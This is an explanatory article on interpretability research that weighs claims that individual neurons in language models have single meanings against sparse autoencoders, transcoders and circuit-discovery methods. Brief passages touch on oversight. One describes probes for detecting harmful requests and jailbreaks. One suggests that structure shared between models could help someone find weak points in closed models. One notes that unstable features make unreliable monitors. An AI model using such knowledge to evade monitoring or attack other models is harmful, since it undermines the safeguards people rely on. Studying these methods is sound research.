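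None of this refutes the mathematics of the toy model. The pentagon appears under the conditions that Elhage and colleagues set, but Cammarata disputes whether the neurons of real networks meet those conditions often enough to matter to someone studying them. Superposition could also occur in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, where it means only that there are more features than dimensions. Readable neurons would not rule that out.

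### What the percentages count

In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI managed to interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open-weight model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

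The 1.7 and 90 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and the researchers tested how well the explanation alone predicted the neuron's activations. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent. The 2026 figures are based on how many neurons or poles a person or an AI tool judged to have one main meaning.

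A neuron can pass either test and fail the other. The "pr" neuron has a single meaning on Cammarata's account, but an explanation of it could score badly if it left out the encoded web addresses or failed to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each word. Conversely, "responds to cat faces and car fronts" might predict a neuron's activations very well even if the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

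Comparing GPT-2 XL with itself removes the difference between models. Sampling error is not a serious problem either, since a random sample of 500 neurons gives the 70 percent figure a margin of error of about 4 points. But the question has changed, and the tools for answering it are much better. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to score the same neurons by the same rule with both the 2023 tools and the current ones.

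Counting poles rather than whole neurons also makes a difference. In many recent models a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The lists g and u are parameters. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the first factor, called the gate, is usually near zero or positive, while the second can have either sign. Strong positive and strong negative activations push the rest of the network in opposite directions and may respond to different inputs, so it is reasonable to examine these two poles separately. But if 90 percent of poles have one main job, and whether one pole does is independent of whether the other does, only 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs can differ. The distinction barely matters for GPT-2's neurons because their activations hardly ever go far below zero.

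Auditors also disagree because of weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The more of these weak responses an auditor includes, the more related things the neuron seems to mean. The tools also make mistakes. Some of the Titanic neuron's responses seemed unrelated because the tool used only earlier text and missed the word "boat" just after them. Counting only strong activations, in smaller samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 percent. He gave a headline figure partly because early readers felt lost without one, but he advises against relying on it too heavily.

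### Testing descriptions by prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, puts less weight on whether a neuron's inputs look alike. It reports on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model raised its loss on text by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly justifies focusing on strong activations when naming neurons, although an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

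Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct job. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by use helps when people lack the concept that a neuron represents, because nobody has to see at once what its inputs have in common. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

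AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, replacing its activations with token-by-token predictions made up for 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching it off. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

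The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text rarely resembles a neuron's favourite input. A passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions, only about 2 percent of the passages the judge picks out will activate the neuron. The 73 percent figure is better evidence because it measures how well the description can stand in for the neuron inside the working model.

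Work outside Goodfire supports parts of the case. Months before Cammarata's essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output.

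One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the evangelist is John. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

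A neuron's output is always the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. If that list combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron could add both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90 percent, because it concerns outputs rather than inputs. A neuron that helps produce "John" for two different reasons still has two different conditions for firing, and predicting its behaviour requires knowing both.

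### Shared patterns across models

Gong, Lai and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found a similar polysemantic structure in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. This suggests that networks don't combine features arbitrarily, since models trained separately should then combine them differently. Interventions based on this structure also changed the behaviour of larger Llama and Gemma models, so some of it seems to transfer.

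That fits Cammarata's view that features share a neuron for a reason, but superposition could produce the same result. In the pentagon, two neighbouring features active at full strength cause a total squared error of 0.19, compared with 1.69 for two that are not neighbours. Training therefore favours placing features that often occur together on neighbouring corners. Similar texts contain similar combinations of features, so models trained on them may arrive at similar arrangements even if the overlapping features are unrelated in meaning.

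Because of this transfer, someone who wants to manipulate a closed commercial model could first look for weak points in a small open one. A researcher could also use the similarity between models to apply what is known about one to another.

### How much one meaning per neuron would explain

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He objects, among other things, that the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. "Diy" and "do it yourself" clearly belong together, but it is less obvious that "iy" belongs with them.

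Cammarata anticipates this objection and argues that why things share a neuron matters far more than where one draws the line. That is a fair answer if the aim is to find out how networks learn. It is less satisfactory for predicting what a neuron will do next, because a history that makes sense afterwards may not have been predictable. The prediction tests of Tigges and colleagues are a better response to this objection than any percentage of neurons with a single meaning could be, since a description that is too vague should predict badly. A study that applied a fixed standard to the neurons of several models, with human raters who didn't know which description belonged to which neuron, would help settle the remaining questions.

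Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron. Researchers can describe its responses to the inputs they have seen, but they cannot rule out a different response in untested situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a related point, noting that the original purposes of mechanistic interpretability included explaining surprising behaviour and anticipating problems. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts for which it is most needed. The Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes is harmless, but it shows how easily a small sample could miss a rare response.

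Goodfire's methods reduce this risk without removing it. Agents can search for inputs that activate a neuron, including ones not found in any collection of text, and tracing the neuron's connections can reveal a use that its common inputs do not suggest. Cammarata also expects understanding to accumulate as it does in a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be. If so, a mistaken description should eventually clash with those of the surrounding neurons. To test whether this happens soon enough to be useful, researchers could plant false descriptions and see how many the method catches.

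The hardest objection is that neurons can do something in combination that none of them does alone. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but ordinary computation also relies on combinations. In Lindsey and colleagues' account of how a model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum and another finds its last digit, and neither gives 95 alone. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an early and hopeful response to the essay, allowed for this possibility when it warned that Cammarata could be right about the discovery but wrong about what it means.

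The number of neurons involved makes the objection more serious. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test kept the strongest activations for each token, set the others to zero, and measured how many neurons a model needed to keep its loss within 2.9 percent of the original. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent. The number also rose in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

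The sparsity in Goodfire's result also depends partly on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included its neurons, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8 percent in the original test. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons received them.

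These results test sparsity, not whether each neuron has one meaning, so Cammarata's 90 percent could still be right. But if 3 percent of the 286,000 neurons behind one token of the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, in line with his estimate for Qwen3-32B, about 8,600 neurons would be unexplained for that token alone. The 286,000 neurons also form about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs will have no effect worth explaining, but a list of what each neuron means isn't enough to identify the ones that do.

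## What is lost when activations are split into features

Researchers who doubt that neurons are the right units to study usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often call these entries features, which assumes that each one matches something the model represents. Several experiments have tested this assumption.

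### From an activation to a few labels

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the method as two steps and a loss:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × S(z)

Here h is the list of numbers the model computes at one position in the text. The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) turns it into a longer list z, with one number for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of those numbers to zero. Each entry has a direction, which is a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in z and adds the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ, plus a sparsity penalty S(z), which is often the sum of the numbers in z. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers, a design called TopK.

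Suppose the word "tribunal" in a French court judgment produces the activation h = (2.2, 4.6, 3), and the dictionary has four entries. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, σ is ReLU, and the offsets are zero.

| Entry | Direction | Match with h | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| French | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Baseball | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −1 | 0 |
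| Questions | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −5.16 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1), or (3, 4, 3), which leaves a remainder of (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The squared error is 1, about 3 percent of the activation's squared length. With α = 0.1, the loss is 1 + 0.1 × 8, or 1.8. A fifth entry pointing along the remainder would lower the loss to 0.9, but in a dictionary of fixed size it would have to replace another entry. Someone who reads only the labels sees "legal language, 5" and "French, 3" but not the remainder, which later layers of the model may still use.

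After training, a person or a language model labels each entry based on the passages that activate it most, as with neurons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for a second model to check a label. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly each token activates the entry. In detection, it identifies the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the ones that activate the entry. Simulation takes the most compute of the three.

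A transcoder has the same parts but a different target. It receives the input x of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + α × S(z), where z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, while a transcoder describes a step of computation. Each transcoder feature has a condition for firing and a fixed effect on the output, so researchers can trace influences from one feature to the next. Lindsey and colleagues used a version of this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

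### The error that remains in larger dictionaries

If the remainder came only from a shortage of entries, a large enough dictionary would remove it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, start from a curve that earlier researchers fitted to one layer of a GPT-4 model:

error = A × n^(−c) + B

Here n is the number of dictionary entries, and A, B and c depend on how many are active at once. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but B stays the same.

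*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 active entries per token, it was 65.3 percent for a dictionary of 16,000 entries, 68.1 percent for 32,000, 70.3 percent for 64,000 and 72.0 percent for 128,000. The fitted curve levels off at 76.0 percent, so about a quarter of the variation would be lost even with unlimited entries and data. That ceiling is an extrapolation, and it holds only for 32 active entries. Another type of SAE, with 32,000 entries and about 100 active per token, reached 76.3 percent, but a reader would have about three times as many labels to consider for each token.

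*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the remainder, the part of an activation that the features fail to reconstruct, into features missing from the dictionary, error that a linear formula can predict from the activation, and nonlinear error. Choosing the active dictionary entries more carefully reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. The remainder can also affect the model more than its size suggests. According to earlier work cited by Zaher and colleagues, replacing an activation with its reconstruction can raise a model's loss several times as much as a random change of the same size.

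Zaher and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the shape of the activations. They fitted curves to 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and found that larger dictionaries helped less in layers whose activations varied in more independent ways. In 150 artificial datasets whose curvature they could set separately, more strongly curved data left more error at the largest dictionary size. The evidence that some error would remain in the real models however large the dictionary is weaker, because only six layers in each model had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate that error.

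### Features that form curves and surfaces

In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also reports curves for temperatures and years, and a curved surface on which colours are arranged by hue and lightness. Such a curve or surface is called a manifold. When the researchers moved an activation from one day towards the next, the model's output changed smoothly, so the model uses the shape.

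An SAE can represent a circle of the days of the week in several ways. Four entries pointing north, south, east and west reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active at a time, but none of them stands for a day. Seven entries, each pointing at one day, are easier to label, but if only one is active at a time, they can't exactly reproduce the points between days. The squared error, averaged around the circle, is then about 6.5 percent of the squared radius, and doubling the number of entries to 14 cuts it to about 1.7 percent.

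Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture and the second shattering. The five types of SAE they trained on Llama fell in between, with many overlapping entries that each cover part of a curve. They call this dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where an entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and one about extreme heat fires at the other. Among the entries for calendar years, some fire on every tenth year and others follow the decade. Each label may be accurate, but someone reading them one at a time would not learn that the model arranges years along a curve.

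Curves may also affect what larger dictionaries learn. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines whether an SAE could scale badly because of how it divides its capacity between manifolds. As a dictionary grows, it might keep splitting a common curve into finer pieces, as in the step from seven entries to 14, and still lack entries for rare features.

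Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, also works poorly when the activations lie on a curve. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, points out that a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts through the middle of the circle, where there is no day. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the line's midpoint is only 22 percent as far from the centre as the days are. Balsam thinks this explains why weak steering often does nothing and strong steering produces gibberish. Goodfire gets better control by following the curve, which it has done to change the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein.

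In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) change the dictionary itself, using block-sparse featurizers that group directions into small blocks. These featurizers limit how many blocks are active but let the numbers inside an active block take any value, so one block of two directions can represent a circle. On artificial data built from known circles, spheres and other shapes, the blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variance, compared with about 53 percent for a TopK SAE. This advantage is unsurprising because the data matched the assumptions behind the blocks.

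In DINOv3, a vision model, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues found previously unreported manifolds for lighting and for shadows, and showed that the well-known curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1 all read from one continuous manifold. The drawback is that a person has to interpret a position in a space of several dimensions, whereas an SAE gives a single strength for each label.

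### Different runs, different dictionaries

The four compass entries would reconstruct the circle equally well if rotated by any angle, so two training runs may well produce different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted an entry as shared if the other SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. The SAEs shared 42 percent of 32,000 entries for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 percent of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Within the same model, larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage of their entries.

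Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the entries in a given SAE had no match in any of the others. Some of these had accurate labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So even an accurately labeled entry may not appear in a second run, and any single run probably misses entries that people could interpret.

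Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study what the unstable entries do. An entry had on average a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. They used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions, so this higher figure does not contradict the earlier one. Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones responded more often to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable entries.

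Unstable entries also contributed less. Switching off four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to account for their firing less often, did less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. This suggests that SAEs pick up real structure but divide it up differently each time, so one particular entry may be an unreliable way to monitor a model.

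### Good labels from untrained networks

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check that replaces a model's parameters with random numbers, and it also works on SAEs. Heap and colleagues applied it to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they drew random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They trained SAEs on the original and randomised models, then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test labels for 100 entries from each SAE.

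Trained and randomised models had similar scores in many settings, especially with the larger models. But a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new list of random numbers scored close to chance.

A randomised network has learned nothing about language, but it can still respond to the same word similarly each time. An SAE can then find an entry for that word, and a label naming the word will be correct. One difference between the trained and randomised models did not show up in the scores. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomised models they still responded to only one or a few. So SAEs can reflect what a model has learned, but a high average label score is not evidence that they do.

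### Neurons in disguise

Transcoders allow a more direct comparison because the layer they imitate has its own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and reported that many entries closely match a single neuron in both what activates them and what they add to the output. These neuron-like entries were a minority of each dictionary but made up about half of all activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

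The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, again changing only the random starting values.

| Dictionary size | Entries that reappeared in the other run | Neuron-like entries among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Even in a dictionary with a million entries, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. But the number of reappearing entries that didn't resemble a neuron grew from 2,200 to 11,500, so wide transcoders capture some repeatable structure beyond the neurons. In the largest dictionary, those entries accounted for only about 3 percent of activations.

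Another test compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a public transcoder for the same layer scored about 0.3. Its neuron-like entries alone scored about the same, while the other entries alone scored about 0.05. The other entries therefore seem to help the transcoder match the layer's output without matching how the layer computes it. In TopK transcoders, many of these other entries had also moved little from their random starting directions.

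Transcoders still did better than neurons at recognising two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of 1,500 phrases, the passage that most strongly activated the best transcoder entry contained the phrase. For neurons, this was true of almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons with mixed meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner entries for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that transcoders can separate their meanings. They are unsure to what extent the model itself represents the separated concepts.

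### Known targets and unexpected finds

One practical test of a dictionary is whether it helps detect something people care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The researchers expected that a probe limited to a few SAE entries would work better on unfamiliar prompts because it could fit fewer accidental patterns.

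The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked for synonyms or for the text in capitals. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fit them and handled similar prompts well, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic SAE research lower priority.

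In an online exchange about the work, the researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. That is a fair objection to the probes with one or 20 entries, but it does not explain why a linear probe trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction also did worse on new prompts. That probe could use every number in the reconstruction, so some of the information it needed was probably in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

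SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for, because they don't need labelled examples of a target, as linear probes do. Smith and colleagues used SAE probes to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then corrected the data. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

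Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups of entries that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. They recovered the known manifolds for temperature and colour, and found an unexpected one for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. In another use, which Balsam described to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire runs new training data through a model it has already interpreted before training further, looks for active concepts that nobody meant to reinforce, and traces them to particular examples.

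Marks sees more value in SAEs when people know what is wrong but lack the data to isolate it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and he accepts that the task was easier than he had thought.

### The cost of collecting activations

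Training an SAE requires activations from a very large number of tokens. If a model's lists are 7,000 numbers long and each number takes 2 bytes, one billion tokens need

7,000 × 1,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14 terabytes

for a single layer. Saving all the layers of a 60-layer model would take 840 terabytes. The dictionary is large as well: with a million entries, the encoder and decoder for one layer have about 14 billion parameters between them.

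Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE can be trained on a smaller store of activations by reusing them many times. This cut storage in their experiments by a factor of 4 to 64, depending on the dictionary and the length of training, with almost no loss of quality. For 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary of 16,000 entries needed a store of 20 to 40 million activations, and one of 128,000 entries needed 160 to 320 million. If that trend continued, a dictionary of a million entries would need more than a billion activations.

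Reusing stored activations cannot recover a feature that never occurs in them. If each token independently has a 1 in 100 million chance of containing a feature, a store of 40 million activations has about a 67 percent chance of lacking it. Missing the feature would barely lower explained variance, because such a rare feature contributes almost nothing to it. Reuse is therefore riskier for people who use SAEs to look for rare behaviour.

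Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The activations from one layer for three billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken about a year. Goodfire modified software built for running large models quickly and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight graphics processors, so ten such machines could finish in about six hours.

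Goodfire then trained an SAE on these activations and used its entries to steer the model's chain of thought as the model wrote it. These demonstrations show that the method can run on very large models, but they do not measure how much of the activations the SAE missed. Balsam says Goodfire has since repeated its work on training data with the newer Kimi K3. Once the activations are saved to disk, researchers can train a second SAE from different starting values without running the original model again, so they could check which entries reappear at this scale too.

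## Why knowing the parts does not explain the computation

Even with a correct label for every neuron or feature in a model, researchers would still not know which ones produced a particular word or how they interacted. To explain that, they look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### Finding and testing a circuit

The obvious way to find out which neurons matter is ablation, which means switching off a component to see how the output changes. But Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so testing each one separately would take about 459,000 runs for a single prompt. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead estimate the effect of every neuron at once, with one forward and one backward pass through the model. The attribution score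 of a neuron with activation h is

a = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here ŷ is the model's most probable token, and the second factor is the slope of its log probability with respect to the neuron's activation. If the activation is 2 and the slope is 0.3, the score is 0.6, so switching the neuron off should divide the token's probability by about 1.8. This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero, which it may not, so a high score only marks a neuron as a candidate.

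The researchers scored neurons on ten million prompts and kept the top five in each layer for each prompt. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then used a standard clustering program to divide the resulting network into groups, which they call communities, without specifying in advance which behaviours to find.

Each community then had to pass tests on new prompts. The tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after an ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

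D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) × log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

p(v) is the original probability of token v, and q(v) is its probability after the ablation. In plain words, the divergence measures how much less likely the altered model makes the tokens that the original model would have produced. It is zero if nothing changes. If the original model gives "are" 90 percent and "is" 10 percent, and the ablation makes them equally likely, the divergence is about 0.37. If the ablation swaps the two probabilities, it is about 1.76.

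A community is necessary if switching off its neurons causes a divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if switching off all the other MLP neurons in the same layers causes a divergence of at most 0.2. The researchers leave a few "always on" neurons running in this second test because these neurons score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts. Any handful of neurons would look sufficient if the layers contributed nothing to the prediction, so a third test requires that switching off the community and the other neurons together also cause a divergence of at least 0.7.

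### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It includes six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. When Shilov and colleagues switched off these six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median divergence was 4.99, which means the tokens the original model would have produced became roughly 150 times less likely. Switching off six random neurons barely changed most predictions.

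The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons. When the researchers kept only the six and four always-on neurons, the median divergence was 0.053, equivalent to making the original tokens about 5 percent less probable. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the intact model's top prediction was "essential", at 75 percent, but without the community it was "crucial", at 33 percent. Predictions hardly changed for a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the set phrase already makes "example" likely.

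This result is among the cleanest of its kind, but it explains only one property of the next word. The six neurons account for the initial vowel in "essential", but they don't explain why the model preferred "essential" to "important" or "odd". That choice depends on the meaning of the sentence, which reaches the last position through attention and the model's other 26 layers. The researchers left all of these active. If the model had written the whole sentence itself, it would also have chosen "an" one step earlier, perhaps because "essential" was already likely to follow. Explaining that choice would require identifying another circuit.

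### What "explained" means for one prompt in ten

Across all the communities it found, the method explained 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts. A prompt counts as explained if a community of at most 128 neurons passes all three tests in at least one layer. For 8.7 percent of prompts, a single community passed in at least four layers at once, and for 3.3 percent in at least twelve. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so most of the model may remain unexplained even for that 3.3 percent. These are therefore percentages of prompts for which one next-token prediction is partly explained.

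Some of the successes are probably due to chance, because the program can try thousands of communities on each prompt. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller run by shuffling neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities explained 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real ones.

The explained prompts also tend to involve simple behaviour. A language model sorted one set of communities by function, and common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31 percent of the prompts they explained. Retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts, copying names from the prompt and arithmetic, accounted for 2.9 percent. That set explained 5.7 percent of all prompts, so it explained even one layer's part in retrieval or computation for fewer than 1 prompt in 500.

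The other 90 percent of prompts may still be explainable. The discovery data may contain too few examples of a behaviour, or the clustering may separate neurons that work together. The method also examines only the last position of the prompt, so it would miss neurons that process the 2 and the 5 in "2+5=" before the model reaches the equals sign. But some computations may be spread over so many neurons that no small group can replace a layer.

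### From a list of neurons to an account

In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues started from a chosen behaviour instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B beginnings of sentences such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how strongly the model preferred "like" to "likes". They rated a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the preference for the correct verb form, measured with only the circuit intact, with every neuron ablated, and with the full model. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. Completeness is the same formula computed with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, and it should be 0. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 brought both scores close to ideal.

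Connections are harder to reduce to a small set than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. A person can read 200 neuron descriptions in an afternoon but can't follow that many connections.

The researchers also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program found 257 neurons with high scores, and they chose 23 whose descriptions made sense for the task. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Turning down the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's answer, but changing those of the group for the idea of a state did not. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group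 could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

Experiments support the short explanation, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But it covers 23 of the 257 neurons, and people chose those 23 partly because they fitted an explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways of grouping them.

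### The same task, different circuits

A circuit that explains how a model adds should reappear when the numbers change, and removing it should harm addition more than other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties, which it calls consistency and specificity, on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10 percent of units as the circuit. The units were either whole attention heads and MLP blocks or single neurons, and each kind was scored with two attribution methods.

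| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples | 78 to 89% | about 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 to 5.4 points | 27 to 29 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so knowing that addition uses it reveals little about how the model adds. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but most of their neurons changed from one example to the next. A preliminary test with SAE features in one model gave much the same result.

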